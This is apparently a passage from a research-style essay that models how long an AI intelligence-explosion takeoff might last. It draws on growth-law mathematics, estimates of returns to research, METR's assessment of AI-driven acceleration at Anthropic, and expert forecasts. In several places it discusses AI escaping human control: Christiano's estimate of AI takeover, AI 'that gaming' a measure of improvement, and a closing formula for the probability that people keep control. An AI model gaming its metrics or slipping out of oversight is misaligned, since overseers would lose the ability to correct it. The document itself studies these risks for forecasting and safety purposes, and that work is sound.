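Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate is *c*A^ε. If ε is above 0, each doubling takes less time than the one before (24% less with ε = 0.39). If ε is exactly 0, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If ε is below 0, the AI researchers multiply but the problems get harder even faster, so software keeps improving but its growth rate falls.

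Researchers often state the same condition in terms of the returns to software research, r = λ/β, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Since ε = β(r − 1), progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. (Ord uses the letter r differently, for the exponent 1 + ε.)

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software efficiency doubled every year while the number of researchers doubled every 18 months, r would be about 1.5.

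Eth and Davidson (2025) made this comparison for Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from several areas of machine learning and computer science. They found that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which puts r above 1. They concluded that the first AI able to do all AI research could produce far more advanced systems within months, even without new chips.

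In September 2026, a larger group came to a similar view in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to a Chinese news report, 董's *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper cites central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research.

The estimates of r are uncertain enough that there may be no explosion. The GovAI paper cites one with a 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) fits a log-normal distribution to that interval and finds a 74% chance that r is above 1. The historical data also come from years when companies were adding both chips and people. If the chips produced much of the progress, r is lower for a company that adds only AI researchers.

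### From the exponent to a date

Li and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from the GovAI paper, so ε = 0.39. They assume that software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, a growth rate *g* of ln 2 / 4.5, or 0.154 per month.

Under the growth law, the quantity A^(−ε) falls at a constant rate, ε*c*. When it reaches zero, A is infinite. This happens at the time

T* = 1/(ε*g*)

which is 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or 16.65 months. If ε is 0.1 instead, T* is about 65 months, and if ε is 1, it is about 6.5 months.

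Because ε is the difference between two numbers that are both near 1, a modest error in either can change T* several-fold. Lowering λ from 1.40 to 1.11 would cut ε to 0.1 and nearly quadruple T*. A λ of 1.40 is also surprising, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Ord, following Jones, puts λ at no more than 1 because researchers duplicate work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, ε would be slightly negative and there would be no explosion. If r stayed at 1.39 instead, ε would be 0.28 and T* would be about 23 months.

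Nobody expects software efficiency to become infinite, so the GovAI authors treat T* as the point where the model breaks down. Physical limits must eventually push r below 1. Li and colleagues recall an earlier warning from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

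T* is not the arrival date of superintelligence either. That would take some finite gain in software, and the growth law gives the time needed for a gain of any size:

*t* = (1 − (A/A₀)^(−ε)) / (ε*g*)

where A₀ is the starting efficiency. The table applies this to gains of a thousandfold and a millionfold, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months.

| ε | T* | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
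|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 0.39 | 16.65 months | 15.5 months | 16.6 months |
| 0.1 | 65 months | 32 months | 49 months |
| 0 | never | 45 months | 7.5 years |
| −0.1 | never | 65 months | 16 years |
| −0.39 | never | 19 years | 302 years |

The size of the gain matters more than anything else when ε is negative, but it hardly matters when ε is 0.39 or more, because the last doublings then take almost no time.

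Nobody knows which gain corresponds to superintelligence. A thousandfold gain in A gives a company a thousand times as many AI researchers, but they are no more able than the current ones. Ord points out that this is an explosion of efficiency rather than intelligence. The AI could also work on making itself smarter, so takeoff might be faster than the model implies. But even unlimited computing power might not produce AI that excels at tasks whose results nobody can score cleanly.

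The durations in the table are also proportional to the length of the first doubling. If that doubling took a third as long, every entry would be a third as long. Eth and Davidson argue that companies will be able to run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, which would make progress much faster than today's from the start.

### What an uncertain exponent does to the prior

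A forecaster who is unsure of ε can put a prior on it and calculate the resulting distribution for T*. Suppose ε is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. T* is longer than *t* only if ε is smaller than 1/(*gt*), so

P(T* > *t*) = 1/(*gt*) = 6.5 months / *t*

for any *t* above 6.5 months. The chance of a longer wait halves each time *t* doubles, and it falls slowly enough that the average wait is infinite, even though the explosion is certain to happen.

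A flat prior on ε resembles the log-uniform prior but puts more weight on short durations. It gives a 90% probability that T* is between 6.5 and 65 months, 9% that it is between 65 and 650 months, and 0.9% that it is between 650 and 6,500 months. A log-uniform prior would give the three ranges equal probability. Doubling the duration cuts the probability per month to a quarter under the flat prior on ε, compared with a half under the log-uniform prior.

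To get a log-uniform prior over T*, the forecaster would also need a log-uniform prior over ε, which means thinking ε is as likely to fall between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.1 and 1. That is hard to defend, because ε is the difference between λ and β and can be negative, so there is no reason for its values to be concentrated just above zero. Someone who accepts the growth law should therefore give less weight to extremely distant blow-up dates than the log-uniform prior does.

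Li and colleagues proved that the same 1/*t* tail appears for any prior on ε that is smooth and positive at zero. Assuming that r is above 1, their log-normal distribution for r gives a median T* of 17.3 months, with a 15% chance that T* is more than five years and a 7.4% chance that it is more than ten.

However, the long tail is in T*, whereas a takeoff ends after a finite gain. In the table, values of ε slightly above and slightly below zero both produce a thousandfold gain in about 45 months, although only the positive value leads to a blow-up. In this model, a takeoff lasts several decades only if ε is clearly negative, the gain is enormous or the start is slow.

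### Lumpy progress and early warning

The growth law treats progress as smooth, but real improvements arrive one by one at unpredictable times. Li and colleagues made a random version of the model, in which each improvement multiplies A by the same factor and improvements arrive more often as A rises. Randomness changes the date of an explosion, but they proved that it doesn't change whether one happens, which still depends only on whether r is above 1.

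They also asked how soon an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The table gives their results for ε = 0.39.

| Effect of each improvement on A | Average time to blow-up | 5% to 95% range | Average time until the observer can tell | Average time then left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% gain | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
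| 10% gain | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold gain | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If progress consists of many small improvements, the date is predictable and the warning is long, whereas with a few breakthroughs the observer learns what is happening only weeks or days beforehand. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, since there is no agreed way to count improvements.

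The exercise also assumes an unrealistically well-informed observer, who knows the starting pace and the exact strength of the acceleration and sees every improvement as it happens. Outsiders see model releases and some papers. But a real monitor could use evidence that the exercise leaves out, such as a company's records of how much of its research is done by AI.

Suppose that improvements are doublings, and that a response takes 12 months and must be ready before the blow-up with 95% probability. People would have to begin while software was still doubling no faster than every 5.6 months. The model starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so work on a law that takes a year to pass would have to begin before the model's starting point. Waiting for a better forecast doesn't solve the problem, because the uncertainty is the same percentage of the time remaining with ten months to go as with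 one.

### Generation time and Ord's theorem

In the growth law, a better AI speeds up research as soon as it exists. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and showed in August 2026 that it determines whether growth can be singular, that is, reach infinity in a finite time.

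If every generation of AI takes at least a month, at most twelve can fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total after a year is finite, however large the individual gains. Growth can be singular only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, so generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough to have a finite sum. Times of ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on add up to one year, whereas the sum of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on grows without limit, even though these times also shrink towards zero.

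Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and A keeps rising without bound. How much A gains in each generation hardly matters. In one of his examples, the *n*th generation takes a time 1/*n* and multiplies A by 2^A, yet A is finite at every date. In another, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*^1.01 and adds only 1/*n* to A, yet A becomes infinite in finite time.

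The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a singular case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and speed reaches infinity after four years. If no doubling could take less than a month, the acceleration would stop just before the four-year mark. Speed would then grow exponentially, doubling every month.

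Li and colleagues reached a matching result by adding a fixed delay D between finding an improvement and using it in research. They proved that any delay above zero prevents a blow-up, whatever the value of r, though growth is still faster than exponential. With a delay of three months and r = 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. In their equation, a thousandfold gain then takes about 33 months instead of 15.5, and a millionfold gain takes about 43 months instead of 17.

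Ord thinks generation times probably have a minimum. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting its scaffold (the surrounding program that feeds it tasks and tools). Others take months, like improving how a model is trained, or decades, like replacing the machines that print chips. The quickest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they should stop producing gains unless the slower ones advance too. Ord finds a takeoff in stages plausible. Growth would speed up as AI takes over the research and generations get shorter, settle into a much faster exponential once generations reach their minimum length, and level off as the AI nears some limit.

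Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, people would face a decade of progress every year. But the theorem weakens the case for a takeoff in days, because it puts a floor under the duration:

takeoff duration ≥ number of generations × shortest generation time

It also makes an explosion harder to recognise. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would never reach a singularity, but someone using the standard growth law would conclude that one was coming. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can show whether a singularity is coming without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, and suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

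### Experiments, chips and factories

Eth and Davidson consider two obstacles to an explosion driven by software alone. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments AI researchers can run at once, and training each new generation could take months. They reply that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI could keep shortening them as it improved. Ord responds that training time would eventually reach a minimum. Both claims can be right, since training runs might get many times shorter before they stop shrinking, and most of the takeoff could happen in that period.

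The limit on experiments is more serious, because it can change the sign of ε. The growth law assumes that a 1% rise in software efficiency raises effective research effort by 1%. If the extra AI researchers have to queue for chips to test their ideas, effort rises by less, say *s* percent. The exponent is then

ε = λ*s* − β

With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, growth accelerates only if *s* is above 0.72. If *s* is 0.5, ε is −0.31 and a thousandfold gain takes 13 years. Efficient algorithms raise *s* because they also reduce the compute that experiments need. Tasks that only people can do lower it. Disputes about bottlenecks are largely about *s*, which cannot be inferred from the historical estimates of r because companies have never multiplied their researchers a thousandfold without buying chips.

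A weak software loop would not rule out an explosion, since AI could also improve the hardware. The forum post *three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a loop that runs through software alone, one that adds better chip designs and technology, and one that also adds chip production. Wider loops are stronger because more of the inputs to AI grow, but they include factories and machine tools, which take far longer to build than software takes to write.

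In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combined these technological loops with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. They found that growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors made growth singular within six years. The result held despite bottlenecks as long as automation advanced fast enough. It depends heavily on that condition, and the simulation has the same idealised infinity as the growth law. Still, it suggests that factories and other sectors could stretch an explosion from months to years without preventing it.

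### Naam's case against an explosion

The writer Ramez Naam made the most prominent sceptical argument of 2026. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects AI to progress far faster than nearly any other technology has. He also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

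Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, condenses Naam's case into four points:

- OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
- Because of diminishing returns, each gain in AI ability speeds up research by less than the last.
- For the same reason, faster progress will take exponentially more chips and money.
- The rate of AI progress shows no sign of accelerating yet.

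The observations about short tasks and missing acceleration concern the present, when people still do much of the research. In the growth law this means a low *s* and a negative ε, so someone who expects an explosion after full automation would also predict a weak loop now. Even if the loop had closed, the lack of visible acceleration would be weak evidence against an explosion, because an observer in Li and colleagues' model can't recognise an explosion built from large breakthroughs until just before the end. Smith reports that METR, an independent evaluator, has since attributed most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

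The points about diminishing returns are harder to answer, because they would still apply after full automation. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support them. Smith reports that they found AI progress accelerating but each unit of it costing more, and concluded from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The GovAI estimates also imply this, since they put β at 1.01 and ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero. The dispute is over whether AI labour grows quickly enough to compensate. Naam's figure and the GovAI estimate of r differ so widely that the gap probably reflects a disagreement about *s*, which measures what extra AI researchers can achieve without extra chips.

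The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel predicts that within a year of AI becoming good at AI research, it will make as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. In an essay that Smith quotes, Patel compares AI research with mathematics, where AI went in about three years from failing at four-digit sums to solving a Millennium Prize problem. In both fields, people can check answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice, and much of the progress comes from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring areas.

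One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that someone first has to define a measure of improvement that the AI can't game, and that this is most of the work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Wu also thought Patel had been too quick to assume that AI could produce the necessary data. Patel cites a study done with Princeton student Jerry Han that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, but most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating it artificially, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in any other field.

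These replies make it more likely that AI can do the research, but they don't show that it can do so without more chips. Checking a mathematical proof takes little computation, whereas testing an idea about training requires training a model. Patel's own study used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, perhaps as much as $100,000. At that price, the millions of studies that a large number of AI researchers might want to run would be expensive. Naam's objection is strongest here, and only an experiment that multiplies AI labour while holding chips fixed could settle it.

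### Bounds on takeoff duration

The models support a lower bound of about a month on the length of takeoff. Improving the training of a new model now takes months. If AI made that loop ten times as fast, a generation would take a week or two, and a takeoff of four generations would last at least a month. A forecaster could defend a bound of two weeks by assuming fewer generations, or three months by assuming a higher minimum time per generation. A takeoff of a day would need either a single enormous leap or a loop that took seconds and kept producing gains, and none of these models gives a reason to expect either.

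The upper bound depends on what happens if r is below 1. The GovAI paper cites a 90% interval for r of 0.73 to 2.09. A thousandfold gain takes 11 years at the bottom of that interval and six months at the top. A limit of 30 years is reasonable because it allows for a somewhat larger gain, scarce chips or a slower start. If progress is slower still, the software loop has in effect stalled, and that case belongs under the probability of no takeoff. Even a sceptic about explosions need not expect a wait of many decades. In his introduction to Naam's post, Smith was agnostic about an explosion but thought the AI of 2040 would "look godlike" with or without one.

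With these bounds, a log-uniform prior gives a 42% chance of a takeoff under a year and a median of 19 months, compared with 56% and 191 days for the range from 1 day to 100 years. The change comes mostly from ruling out takeoffs of less than a month. These models measure takeoff from the point when AI does all AI research, so a forecaster who measures from the arrival of an automated coder should expect a longer takeoff.

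## Narrowing the range with measurements and expert forecasts

The growth law does not determine how much extra AI labour speeds up research when chips are scarce. AI companies are now adding AI labour to their research, which is close to the experiment that would settle this, but they also keep buying chips. In 2026, one company let outside evaluators examine its results.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

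On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models and how much of the speedup is due to AI. A team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

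The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that this number grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgment was "around twice", and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

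METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as the historical rate, AI is responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

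Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

The public evidence for acceleration is weaker than the headline figure suggests. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone also fit a different account, in which the Mythos model was a sudden jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make that account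 hard to sustain.

A change in training methods could also explain part of the rise. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress. Separate trends for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and other models fit the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. METR's baseline period includes the shift to reasoning models, so the baseline may be low for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are redacted, so readers cannot tell how well METR ruled out this explanation.

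The assessment covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the result applies to messier work. It gives no public figures for separate stages of training. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

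In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on its own researchers' use of AI. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that the heaviest 10% of users among them used about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer and more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. These figures don't measure benefit, since a researcher who uses seven times as much may get only slightly more done. Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring who does the work. The company says Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

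### How much faster researchers must be working

For AI to double the overall pace of progress, it has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

Effective compute grows through both more computing and better software. Suppose each normally contributes half of the growth. If computing keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate, because ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. If software normally contributes two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

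Better software requires both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output without more experiments takes nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates a boost to labour of about ten times, and calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

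Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her assumption about experiments gives reasons both for and against that extrapolation. If labour and experiments matter equally, and better software does not reduce the compute each experiment needs, then *s* in the growth law is 0.5, the case in which a thousandfold gain on a fixed stock of chips takes 13 years. In practice, companies are adding chips, and better software does reduce the compute each experiment needs. The size of that reduction matters more for takeoff duration than whether the present boost is fivefold or tenfold.

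### How the AI Futures Model produces a distribution

The AI Futures Project built its December 2025 model to forecast when takeoff starts and how long it lasts. The model runs many simulations, each with a different random draw of the uncertain inputs. Its probability of a takeoff under a year is the share of simulations that get from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year.

Each simulation first extends the trend in METR's "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It then adjusts the trend for slower growth in chips and staff and for the help AI gives to research. This produces a date for the automated coder, and the simulation measures takeoff from that date.

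From then on, progress depends mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once AI matches the best human researcher at this, improvements in its taste help produce better AI, which has even better taste. Coding matters less and less because the company doesn't have enough chips to test all its code.

Whether this loop accelerates depends on *b*, the time AI needs to double its boost to research divided by the time the previous doubling took, counting only improvements in taste. In the median case *b* is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations *b* is below 1, so the doublings speed up. In 17% it is below 0.7, about the value behind the scenario *AI 2027*. If the first doubling took three months, ten doublings would take about 10 months with *b* at 0.7, two and a half years at 1, and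 six and a half years at 1.2. The model also includes growth in chips, which shortens all three times.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters at the project, adjusted the model's results by judgment:

| From automated coder to superintelligence | Under 1 year | Under 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Model with Lifland's inputs | 26% | 43% |
| Lifland's own forecast, December 2025 | 30% | 60% |

Lifland raised the three-year figure the most because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. But Lifland expected takeoff to start later than the model did, moving the median date for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, with a 10% chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one after 2085. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines.

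In the model, an early start makes a short takeoff more likely because some inputs make AI more useful to researchers both before and after full automation. Among the simulations in which coding is automated in 2027, 35% have a *b* as low as in *AI 2027*, compared with 17% of all simulations, which multiplies the odds by about 2.6. Kokotajlo was not sure the link is real, since a compute overhang could make a late takeoff extremely fast.

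### The November 2026 update

Less than three months before METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues published forecasts with predicted dates only slightly earlier than in their previous ones. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026.

In their update of 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development. METR's assessment was the biggest reason they changed their forecasts.

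One of their methods kept the model but discarded every simulation that did not match the 1.7 figure. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 made the date later, because it implies a slower rise. However, a model that gave so little probability to what happened may have the wrong structure, and keeping only the simulations that matched would not fix that. The team looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

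Simpler methods gave somewhat later dates. Extrapolating from employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028, and extrapolating from Anthropic's figures on the share of its research done by AI gave late 2027. Both methods use cruder mathematics, but neither needs an assumption about the shape of an intelligence explosion.

Most of the update concerns when takeoff starts, but it also gives some information about how long takeoff lasts. A forecaster who expects the superhuman researcher sometime in 2027 and gives a 35–65% chance of AI that does all white-collar work by the end of that year must think the step from one to the other could take only months. The team also cites a toy model by Tom Davidson that reaches superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

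### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa of METR thought the AI Futures Model was too sensitive to inputs that nobody can measure well. Changing the input for whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the model's forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026 he published an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

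Kwa assumes that AI does its share of the tasks so quickly that only the remaining human work holds up research. If AI can do a fraction *f* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so

labour speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f*)

Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90% multiplies it by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Kwa put the automated share, *f*, at 25–50% in January 2026, and the model's median date for passing 99% is around 2032, so the rise from that share to 99% would take about six years.

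Kwa's forecast covers the lead-up to takeoff, and he does not use it to estimate the time from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence. His assumptions are deliberately conservative. In his model, AI never automates all of the work, and there is no separate research taste that could rise above the human level. Most simulations still reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

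The events of 2026 fit Kwa's model poorly if Cotra's tenfold boost is right. A tenfold boost corresponds to 90% automation. Even at the fastest setting Kwa considered, going from 50% to 90% takes a 27-fold rise in effective compute. That would take about 15 months at the growth rates he assumed for early 2026, but only ten months had passed by November. Anthropic's figure for the share of research that Claude leads, about a quarter, also looks low beside 90%. Either the boost is less than tenfold, or AI helps a great deal with tasks that people still lead.

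### What individual forecasters expect

Several people published forecasts in the two weeks after METR's assessment. They were forecasting different events:

| Forecaster | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel | AI much better than people at almost everything, which they would have very little chance of competing with or controlling | About a one in three chance within a year |
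| Mowshowitz | AI that can fully automate AI research | In 2027, with a probability somewhat under 50% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |

Assuming that developers do not slow down, Christiano put the chance of AI taking over within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He put it significantly above 10% if they go at full speed without precautions.

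These are arrival dates, but an early arrival date limits how long takeoff can last. If no automated coder exists today and superintelligence arrives within a year, the time between the two must be less than a year. Someone who agrees with Christiano that superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving within a year should therefore give a takeoff under a year at least that probability. The true figure would be higher, since takeoff could also start late and then go quickly. (The argument fails if an automated coder already exists inside some company.)

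Patel says more about duration. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects automated research to compress so much progress into a single year that AI matches the best experts in every field soon afterwards. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That was reasonable given the evidence at the time. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from the first half of the year, estimated that AI was making research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast. On Cotra's assumptions, a 1.6-fold boost to labour raises the overall pace of progress by only about 13%.

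Others are much more doubtful about early dates. In November 2026, Ege Erdil gave advanced AI about a 20% chance of arriving before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Weighting the two forecasts equally gives a chance of around 35%. They disagree about when takeoff begins, and we can't infer from that alone how long either of them expects it to last.

### Surveys and track records

The best-known survey of AI researchers, run in 2023 and published in 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. According to the AI Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. A machine that is better at every task could do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. By December 2025, combined forecasts from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold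 put the chance of AGI arriving by 2030 at 50%.

Forecasters who study the question full time have also changed their estimates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, *AI 2027*. They later raised this figure to about 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in chips and staff.

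The same group's December 2025 model predicted fully automated coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had brought his median forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed this partly to the time horizon doubling about every 4 months instead of every 5.5. In November they brought their forecasts forward once more. The group deserves credit for publishing its errors, but its forecasts have moved by years within months, so each new one is less certain than it looks at first.

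In 2026 most of the errors were underestimates. Greenblatt, Patel and the AI Futures Project all expected slower progress than METR found. Mowshowitz thinks many forecasters were correcting an earlier failure to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had said about their own pace. He also warns against overreacting, because past observations are noisy and a small change in the rate of acceleration can greatly shift a predicted date.

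Forecasters can check how well they predicted benchmark scores, revenue or the speed of AI research, but they can't yet check their predictions of takeoff duration because no takeoff has finished. Someone who was right about 2026 may have understood the feedback loop, or may have expected fast progress for other reasons.

### Why the forecasts are not independent

These forecasts shouldn't each count as a separate piece of evidence, because they draw on one another and on the same sources. METR's assessment was the largest influence on the AI Futures Project's update, and Cotra and Patel both cite it. The project's December model extrapolates METR's time horizons, and METR's simpler model is Kwa's reduced version of the AI Futures Model. Cotra, Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland also comment on one another's work.

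The log-uniform prior between one month and 30 years gives a 42% chance of a takeoff under a year. Suppose five forecasts each favour a short takeoff by two to one. If the five were independent, they would raise the probability to 96%. If they all only repeated the findings of one assessment, they would raise it to 59%. The right figure is closer to 59%, because the forecasters add some reasoning of their own but very little new data. A similar assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind would add more information than several more opinions about Anthropic.

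### An illustrative updated distribution

The distribution below illustrates what someone who began with a log-uniform prior might now believe about the time from an automated coder to superintelligence. It assumes that takeoff happens and that nobody deliberately slows it. Each figure is the prior probability multiplied by a weight chosen by judgment, then rescaled so that the total is 100%, apart from rounding.

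| Takeoff duration | Log-uniform prior, 1 month to 30 years | Weight | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 months | 19% | ½ | 8% |
| 3 to 12 months | 24% | 2 | 38% |
| 1 to 3 years | 19% | 2 | 30% |
| 3 to 10 years | 20% | 1 | 17% |
| 10 to 30 years | 19% | ½ | 8% |

Takeoffs under three months get a low weight because an automated coder still has to acquire research taste before AI can take over the research, and even the fastest case in the growth-law table took six and a half months. Durations from three months to three years get the highest weight because METR's measurement suggests that the feedback loop is already strong, and most of the recent forecasts imply a takeoff of about this length. Three to ten years remains plausible because, in the AI Futures Model's median case, taste improves too slowly to sustain an explosion. A longer takeoff would require the feedback loop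 to stay weak for a decade while companies kept adding chips.

The updated distribution has a median of about 14 months and gives a 46% chance of a takeoff under a year, up slightly from 42% before the update. The evidence mainly lowers the probability of very short and very long takeoffs. Compared with the original prior, which ranged from 1 day to 100 years, the chance of a takeoff under three months falls from 43% to 8%, and the chance of one over ten years falls from 22% to 8%.

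If there is a 15% chance that AI stalls and never takes off, the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year falls to 39%, and the chance of one lasting less than three years falls from 76% to 65%. In December 2025, Lifland estimated 30% and 60%.

Different weights give noticeably different estimates. A forecaster who thinks METR's result mostly reflects new training methods might use weights of ½, 1, 2, 2 and 1, which give a 25% chance of a takeoff under a year. A forecaster who finds Cotra's extrapolation persuasive might use 1, 3, 2, 1 and ½, which give a 57% chance. The 25% estimate is hard to reconcile with Christiano's one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, so anyone who adopts it has to think Christiano is too confident.

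The choice of scale still matters more than any of these adjustments. A linear-uniform prior over the same range, with the same weights as in the table, gives only a 7% chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year.

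## Calculating the chance that people keep control

The chance of keeping control is the average of the control curve over all the durations takeoff might have, with each duration weighted by its probability:

P(control) = ∫ C(*t*) p(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = *a* to *t* = *b*

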